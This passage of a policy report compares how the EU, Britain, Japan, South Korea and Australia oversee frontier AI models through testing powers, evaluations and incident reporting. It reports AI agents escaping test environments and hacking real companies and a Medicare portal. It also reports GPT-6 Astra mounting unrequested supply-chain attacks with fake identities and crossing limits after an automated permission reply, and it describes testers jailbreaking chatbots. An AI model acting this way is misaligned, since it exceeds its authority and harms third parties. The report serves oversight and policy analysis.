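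### The Commission's powers, in order

The Act sets out four powers in an order that suggests how a case would normally progress.

| Article | Power | Main condition | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Needed to check compliance | Requests in August, more questions by November |
| 92 | Evaluate the model and demand access to it | Information insufficient, or a systemic risk to investigate | None |
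| 93 | Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Necessary and appropriate | None |
| 101 | Fine the provider | Intentional or negligent breach | None |

Under Article 91, each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Under Article 92, the office can test the model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can ask for access through the interface that customers' software uses or by "further appropriate technical means", including source code. Article 92 doesn't mention a version without safeguards, which testers would need for Osprey, but the wording is probably broad enough to cover one. The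 Commission can appoint independent experts to test the model. Northgate could be fined for refusing access, whereas it could simply turn CAISI away.

Article 93 gives the Commission the power that US agencies most clearly lack. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce it. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A provider can offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them legally binding. For example, Northgate might commit to offering Osprey only to hospitals and software makers for two months. If the Commission made that commitment binding, it could fine Northgate for breaking it. The US government reached a similar bargain with Anthropic in June 2026, but had to threaten new export controls to hold the company to it.

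The maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times the California maximum for a single violation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

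These powers are legally strong but have two practical limits. The Act sets no timetable for moving from one step to the next, so a case could take months while the model stays on sale. An order covers only the EU market, so if the Commission withdrew Osprey, someone in Canada could still use it to attack a hospital in Lyon.

### Scientists and outside evaluators

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and the national authorities. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford.

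Article 90 lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk in the EU, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but its provider hasn't said so. The alert has to give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then use any of its powers, but doesn't have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request a company's data if it needs them to do its work. Alerts give outside scientists a formal way to report a danger, which critics of CAISI's informal reporting would presumably welcome. The panel doesn't seem to have issued any by early December.

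Outside evaluators have a different job, because the developer hires them. The code requires independent external evaluations for each systemic risk unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the developer searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. Because there are few good evaluators, the second exception could apply so often that the requirement has little effect. Without it, though, a shortage of evaluators could stop a release for reasons unrelated to the model.

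The AI Office is working out which external evaluators count as qualified. In July 2026 it discussed a proposed scoring system with experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators would need to have expertise in the relevant risk and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. A public score would make it harder for Northgate to choose a lenient or unskilled firm, though Northgate would still choose and pay the firm.

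The office is also looking at embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for months. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, announces a workshop for January 2027. The questions include what embedded evaluators may publish, when a company can redact or delay their findings, and whether a regulator should grade them. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs. The teams would answer to a public authority, which would solve the payment problem, but US companies and their government would probably resist the proposal strongly.

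### The information requests of August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported on them by the 26th. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv what the safety requests covered:

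- how a company prevents people, or an AI system, from stealing the model
- how much access outside evaluators get, and what the company does with their advice
- how it monitors the model's use after release

Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports more than 30 on copyright alone, though that figure may be the total for both topics. By either count, most of the first round of enforcement concerned training data rather than dangerous abilities. The office also sent companies guidance on conducting external evaluations, which Virkkunen stressed need enough time as well as expertise.

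Mätzler describes the letters as "simple" requests. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores one can get a second, and the Commission can fine it for ignoring the second. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November that all the companies had replied.

The Commission did not at first name the companies that received its letters. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among them, as dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports. No US body has tried to make the Chinese companies answer questions about safety. It is not known whether their answers to the Commission were useful.

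### Incidents and the missing picture

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests during the summer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models gained access to three other organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

On 6 November the office sent the two companies more specific questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which took place in Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

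In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen acknowledges that the companies had filed incident reports but says the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* supports her view, reporting that Anthropic identified its three cases only after reviewing more than 140,000 test runs. A five-day deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of a breach does little good if that happens months after the breach.

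Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to report a May incident in which its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The duty to report already applied, but the power to fine didn't start until August, so it is unclear what penalty the Commission could impose.

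Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By then, more than three months had passed since the August letters, whereas Osprey goes from failed test to public launch in six weeks.

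The only publicly known test of a frontier model by an EU body happened outside this process. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, negotiated for months before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*. The US government had tightly restricted the model's distribution abroad, and an EU official conceded that the same thing could happen again. Article 92 can't easily solve this problem. If the Commerce Department forbids a US company to give foreigners access to a model and the Commission demands access, the company has to choose between a European fine and American criminal penalties, and it would almost certainly obey the US government.

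### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during testing, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether the Commission can act on them. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say the current rules don't apply to the testing phase and leave Europeans unprotected.

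The Commission rejects this, but its officials have described the law in different ways. It told Soares that a provider's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who took a narrower view, saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. A company that tested a dangerous model carelessly would break the law under the first view even if nothing went wrong, but under the second only if the model got out and affected the EU market.

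There are reasonable arguments for and against applying the Act to a model before its release. Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that it doesn't apply when a model attacks a real company. But the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the attack on Hugging Face. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market. On that view, the Act is hard to apply to a model that nobody has sold.

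Bloomberg's sources suggest a third route, treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This could work well against a company that already sells models in Europe and has promised in its framework to control such risks. It would be weakest against a company that develops a model, uses it internally and never releases it, because the Act's recitals exempt some purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. The AI Office could therefore have the least authority over the most capable systems, which companies haven't released yet. Only a court can settle this, probably in a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic.

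### Release without approval

A provider doesn't have to wait for the AI Office before it releases a model. Northgate could launch Osprey in the morning and send the model report later that day. If it sent an interim report instead, the office might not get the full results for another three weeks. Even if the office read the results quickly, it would still have to ask questions, arrange access and run tests while the public was already using the model.

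Virkkunen responds that companies shouldn't sell systems they describe as very dangerous, and that the Act exists to stop firms under competitive pressure from releasing models without enough testing. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, calls the rules "fully fit for purpose" in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* and says they have already forced companies to hand over information, without giving details. The system also avoids making every release wait for a small office that might take months, a needless delay for harmless models. It works reasonably well for models on the developer's servers but badly for open-weight models, because an order issued after release can't recall the weights.

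Staffing is the more immediate problem. The office's roughly 125 staff also handle research funding, innovation policy and the rest of the AI Act, so only some of them can assess a cyber evaluation critically. Benifei wants more technical staff, operational independence and political backing. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin agrees that the office needs far more people and expertise. The Commission can bring in outside experts, and it is building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those are ready, the office depends heavily on information from companies. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, calls for the means to check providers' claims about computing power and evaluation results, and for the Commission to use all its powers.

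Even a well-staffed AI Office would need its superiors in the European Commission to act. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. The Commission has fined large US companies before, including €890 million against Google in July 2026 under a competition law for digital markets, so it may be willing to act. But an order to withdraw the best American AI model would be harder to defend in a trade dispute than a fine for how a company ranks search results.

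Pandit sees market restriction as one of the Act's strongest tools but doubts that it would prevent the next incident, because a company can say it has shut down the model and now uses another. He suggests checking whether signatories keep their promises in the code, and specifying what the office could require of them, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the company has fixed the problem. The office could do much of this with its existing powers, without waiting for a court to decide how far the Act applies inside the laboratory.

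## The UK AI Security Institute and its counterparts

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has nearly as many staff as the European AI Office but none of its powers. It can't demand a test result, delay a release or fine a developer. Developers still let it test most leading Western models before launch, often with some safeguards turned off, and they use its findings to repair those safeguards. There seems to be no public evidence that its findings have ever stopped or delayed a release.

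### Founding, name and money

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created the UK AI Security Institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. By February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release, and by May it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its progress reports.

In February 2025 a new government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse material, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer links with the defence ministry's scientists. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's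 work wouldn't change. That seems mostly true of its testing for loss of control, since two months later it released RepliBench, a benchmark of the abilities a model would need to copy itself.

By May 2026 the institute had roughly 100 employees from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million of government money, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times feature carried by The Indian Express. That sum presumably covers several years, because it is several times the yearly budget implied by the comparisons with CAISI. In October the government promised another £120 million, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in The Straits Times.

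### Access by agreement

UK AISI relies on voluntary agreements with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for access to their models. It expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that only Britain and the United States have access to nearly all of the major Western companies' frontier models, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

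For cyber tests, developers switch off the classifiers that would normally block an attack. UK AISI has also been able to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, which helps testers tell a mistake from a deliberate choice. Private testers can get less access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that Apollo Research, an evaluation company, had three days with Astra and could see its reasoning for two of them.

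In return, developers have their models tested by skilled attackers. The Times reporter watched four of the institute's experts ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team sends such results to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits this kind of cooperation with stronger safeguards against biological misuse.

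Some evidence suggests that safeguards have improved. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the institute's testers once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many forbidden requests, but needed several hours a few model generations later. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tried. It is unclear how much of the improvement is due to UK AISI, since developers also pay private firms to look for jailbreaks.

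The arrangement also depends on Washington, as became clear when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models first. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that Narayan said on 12 October that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In its announcement, carried in WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government credits "work with leading AI developers and the US Government". It isn't clear how long the interruption lasted, because UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch on 3 September.

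### Mythos and the simulated company network

UK AISI measures models' ability to carry out cyberattacks partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. "The Last Ones", a 32-step range that the institute later used to test Kimi K3, starts with reconnaissance and ends with control of the whole network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. A model can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes, in each attempt.

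In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview couldn't finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the result is weak evidence of how well it attacks industrial systems.

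The institute then received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be luck, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before, which makes a real improvement more likely. This complicates any system of review before release, because a developer can keep training a model after the government has tested it, without changing its name, and the tested version may then be weaker than the one customers get.

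The institute drew the same limited conclusion about Mythos as it later did about Kimi K3, because neither range had defenders and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also started building harder ranges.

### GPT-6 Astra and the unrequested attacks

UK AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets nobody had told it to attack. It based the tests on real cases in which models had tried to slip malicious code into open-source software, a method called a supply-chain attack because it reaches everyone who later uses the software. With the developer's cyber classifiers off, the testers gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise, told it that earlier attempts had failed, and made it look as though someone had accidentally left the internet connected. Other language models simulated the internet, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system.

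GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive the software's developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing correct security reviews.

In the results OpenAI published at launch, Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, but in only 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the rules excluded internet use more clearly. The 29.2% figure, which UK AISI published on 28 September, presumably comes from different runs, so it doesn't show that the model got worse.

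Astra often asked for permission first. In some runs it went ahead after only an automated reply, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This is worrying because it suggests that a model can recognise a limit and still justify crossing it. But Astra also often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that the environment is simulated, the tests are much weaker evidence of what it would do on the open internet. UK AISI calls this the main limitation of its results. It adds that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly decided that part of a real environment was simulated and then acted outside their limits.

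### Whether the findings changed a release

Anthropic announced on 7 April that it was withholding Mythos Preview from the public because of its own fears about the model's hacking ability. UK AISI published its results six days later. The institute had tested the model before deployment, so Anthropic may have seen some results before it made the decision. Neither organisation seems to have said that the institute's findings determined that decision.

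The evidence is clearer for Astra. OpenAI published UK AISI's main findings in the system card on 3 September, the day it began releasing the model, so it knew about the unrequested attacks when it went ahead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes stronger protections against unauthorised actions, and the system card includes a new monitor that can pause a conversation when the model seems to be acting outside its instructions. But OpenAI based this monitor on one it already used internally, and it had tightened its internal controls because of the Hugging Face attack. UK AISI's results may have encouraged OpenAI to add the monitor, but nothing published shows that they did, or that they changed the launch date.

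A government might reasonably have allowed Astra's release anyway, because OpenAI's normal safeguards should block this behaviour and the clearer rules nearly eliminated it. But the British system did not require any official to consider whether Astra should be released.

### From a test to public advice

UK AISI's findings also go to ministers, the security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their networks. They can act on a finding without the developer's consent because they advise the people who might be attacked. If UK AISI had tested the invented model Osprey, the NCSC could have warned hospitals to prepare. A minister could have asked Northgate to wait but couldn't have ordered it to.

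The route worked quickly in December 2026. UK AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a tougher cyber range, with the American firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The range had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

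| Published | Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
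| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took about 15 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The result is less decisive than it looks in the table because a mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, one of Windows' stronger protections was off, and no security team was watching.

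On the day UK AISI published the results, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, told organisations to fix security flaws within hours and to disconnect old systems they can't maintain. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes his warning that the tests don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also admitted that none of the advice was new. A bank can probably follow it, but a hospital that needs months to replace an old scanner will struggle.

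UK AISI presents its public work as evidence and leaves policy recommendations to others. This probably helps it stay on good terms with developers and ministers. But readers who learn how often Astra misbehaved still can't tell whether the government's own experts would have released it.

### An accident at the institute

In 2026 the institute caused an incident of the kind it tests for, when AI agents it was running took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models over 122 runs. UK AISI says it deliberately allowed internet access and turned the classifiers off to approximate the conditions of a capable human attacker. The task named the networks the agents could attack and listed several other systems as out of scope. OpenAI counts 19 unsanctioned events, two involving its own GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's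 models.

UK AISI disclosed the incident, changed its security and later published a study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. It ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off. Giving the institute legal powers over developers wouldn't prevent such accidents, and a law that made it test more models would also need rules for the institute itself.

### The dispute over statutory powers

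Defenders of the voluntary system can point to its speed. UK AISI published results on Mythos within a week of the model's announcement, while the EU's ENISA needed months of negotiation. A formal order would also take time, and there is little time before a launch. Defenders can also argue that companies are more candid with a laboratory than with a body that may fine them, and more willing to hand over a version of the model without safeguards.

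The ENISA comparison is weaker than it looks, because the EU's powers to demand access took effect only in August and American restrictions were the main obstacle. A British law might not have overcome them either. But voluntary access is easiest to lose when it matters most, such as when a company expects a bad result or a competitor is about to launch.

A compromise would leave UK AISI as a testing laboratory and give enforcement powers to a separate regulator. Developers would still know that their results could reach the regulator, so this would preserve only some of their trust.

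On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single AI regulator. Its inquiry, described in UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, covered AI harms generally, including many that UK AISI has set aside since 2025. At a hearing in February, the committee learned that at least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The regulators warned that legal powers would achieve little without more money and closer cooperation.

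Other legislators disagree about the remedy. Holmes (2026), in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, argues that a "wait and see, voluntary" approach is no longer acceptable and wants one law covering all uses of AI. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, told the House of Lords in June that he didn't support a single AI regulator and that existing regulators should apply common principles, balanced against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

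Neither position settles who would decide whether a model like Osprey can be released. A hospital regulator can supervise how hospitals use AI, but the danger from Osprey is that people will use it to attack hospitals. A general AI regulator would have the same problem if its law covered only how AI is used, so a bill would have to cover the developer's decision to release a model.

A third proposal does address developers directly. In September the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that would ban artificial superintelligence and monitor the resources needed to build it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which depends on whether a system could make the relevant human authorities ineffective. Enforcing the bill would require a way to test for this before anyone built such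 a system. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support.

### The government's position since September

The governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, but it has repeatedly delayed the bill. According to a UK Parliament transcript, one witness told the human rights committee that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". In August 2026, before the committee published its report, Narayan said he would consider a law requiring testing before release if it became the right tool, but didn't want to obsess over the mechanism, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

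He sounded firmer on 12 October, when he said "We will legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control. The government plans to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is before the House of Lords, to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses. This could give officials better information about accidents, but it wouldn't give them the power to review a model before release.

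Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she added that the reporting duty might fall only on the operators of essential services, the likely victims. If so, a hospital would have to report an attack by Osprey, but Northgate could withhold its test results. The government doesn't seem to have introduced a frontier AI bill by early December, and so far it has put more money into voluntary testing.

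### Japan and South Korea

Like its British counterpart, Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, has no enforcement powers. It is part of a public agency for information technology and has published guides on evaluating and red-teaming AI systems. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate serious problems and advise companies, but it does not provide for fines.

South Korea's AI safety institute does research and evaluation, while the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Under the act, developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the 2023 US order, must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry if the model also meets further conditions. The ministry can investigate violations and order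 a company to stop or correct them.

The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible amount for a leading developer, and the ministry has said it will hold off on fines for at least the first year. The order itself may matter more, since a company that defied it would be openly breaking the law in a large market.

### The international network

In November 2024, UK AISI joined with CAISI's predecessor and counterparts from other countries to form a network of safety institutes. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the European Commission also take part.

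The members work together on testing methods. In a joint exercise in July 2025, they tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, partly to improve how they evaluate systems that act over many steps. They met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on shared best practice, and the Singapore institute's guide for evaluators is part of the same effort. If two institutes use the same token budget and the same rules on safeguards, a government can make some use of another country's result without repeating the test.

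The network doesn't approve models or rule that one is too dangerous. Its members have different legal powers, so a common decision would have different effects in each jurisdiction. The European Commission could enforce it, South Korea's ministry might find grounds for an order, and the British and Japanese institutes could only pass it on. The British and American institutes came closest to a joint review in late 2024, when they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment, but the developers still decided when to release the models.

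## What happens when no body has reviewing authority

In the United States and Britain, no public body has both the power and the duty to judge a frontier model's test results, and Australia seems to be in the same position. Critics blame this gap for results that nobody reads, confusion between agencies, late warnings, secrecy, rushed decisions and auditors who answer to the companies they check. Two breaches in 2026, by a Google model and an OpenAI agent, are good evidence of late warnings but weaker evidence of most of the other problems. Some of these problems would remain even if a government gave one agency the job.

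### The Gemini and Medicare breaches

In May 2026 Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for security risks, gave Google's Gemini an exercise to extract information from a fictional company's systems. A real company had the same name, and a set-up mistake gave the model internet access. Gemini guessed a password and got into the real company's service, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. In two other runs it searched the web for the company's name, found login details belonging to other companies, and used them to enter those companies' systems. Google says the model stopped each time it identified the systems as real.

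Irregular told Google about the breaches at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google says it made sure the three companies knew and that it notified "authorities", but it doesn't seem to have said when, or which ones. Origo's *Elszabadult a Google mesterséges intelligenciája, három valódi céget is feltört* (2026), a Hungarian account, says they were US federal authorities. Google confirmed the breaches publicly only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google had thought the breaches didn't need public disclosure because they did no harm.

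The Medicare breach is much better documented, because an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

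OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.

| Who learned of the breach | Gemini (May) | Medicare (19 June) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | End of July, from Irregular | By 12 August, from its own review |
| Affected organisations | Date unknown | 10 September, from OpenAI |
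| Security authorities | Agency and date unknown | 15 September, from Services Australia |
| National AI safety institute | Unknown | 19 September |
| Public | 18 September, after press questions | 24 September, from the prime minister |

The law did not clearly require any of these notices. In October, Australia was still considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, so OpenAI's email seems to have been voluntary. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September said the breach had no regulatory implications.

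California's SB 53 probably didn't require a report of either breach, since nobody seems to have been hurt and neither model is known to have deceived its own developer. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI has asked the state to amend the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security. That request suggests the current law doesn't clearly cover such conduct.

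The EU's reporting requirement for serious incidents is broader, but lawyers disagree about whether it applies to models being tested. Google also hasn't named the three companies, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them is European.

### Late notice

Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find and record the breach, and another 29 to report it. Services Australia needed the last five days to read the email, confirm the flaw and act.

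A reporting deadline could have shortened only part of this delay. If Australia had copied New York's 72-hour rule and counted from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The portal might then have gone offline in August. But no deadline for reporting known incidents would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. A monitoring rule would have been more useful for that.

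Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's delay but said the government would also examine why its own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That is understandable, but a company can send a short warning first and the details later, which Kwon said OpenAI now intends to do.

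A named recipient would have helped the government. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the agency later rated the incident low impact. Australia's AI Safety Institute, founded earlier that year, heard about the incident nine days after the email. When an adviser asked whether the agency had involved the institute, the agency's security chief replied that the work so far had been on checking and fixing the flaw. The adviser suggested briefing the institute soon, because people would ask when it had been told.

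The security staff sensibly focused on protecting the portal, which was their first job. But an AI specialist might have asked sooner whether the same agent had attacked anyone else. OpenAI's agents had reached data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. A recipient required to ask that question could have warned the other agencies.

The notice OpenAI sent was an incident report, not a test result. It described a flaw in a server and what the agent had done with it, but included no measurement of how well the model could hack and no assessment of whether it was safe to release. An agency that reviewed test results only before public release might never have seen this case, because the agent was internal. To catch it, the agency would have needed authority over incidents or over models that a company uses internally.

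The Gemini breaches happened during a safety evaluation, but Irregular's notice to Google was also about an accident. It is harder to say whether a named recipient would have changed anything, because Google did tell some authority. No recipient could have prevented the breaches in May. If Google told a federal agency in July, officials may have had everything they needed, and only the public learned late. If Google told the agency in September, a deadline would have made a difference.

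A single recipient of the reports might also have noticed that the breaches had a common cause. Irregular's tests had led to breaches by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as well, and it told all the developers in late July. The companies then disclosed the breaches separately over seven weeks. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) points out that this made one supplier's mistake look like four companies losing control of their models. An official who received all four reports in August could have corrected that impression and asked whether other testing firms had made the same mistake.

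### Results that nobody has to read

Neither breach shows an official ignoring a bad test result. GPT-6 Astra is probably the closest example. OpenAI released it without any official having to decide whether UK AISI's findings on unrequested attacks justified a delay. The case shows that no official has a duty to make that decision, though a reviewer with that duty might still have approved the release.

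In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, two critics argue that the government hasn't worked out what its testing is for. Logan Koepke of Upturn asks what role private evaluation leaves for government testers and calls their mission "unclear". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice says that letting developers police their own models without clarifying the government's role weakens independent checks on systems that can cause real harm.

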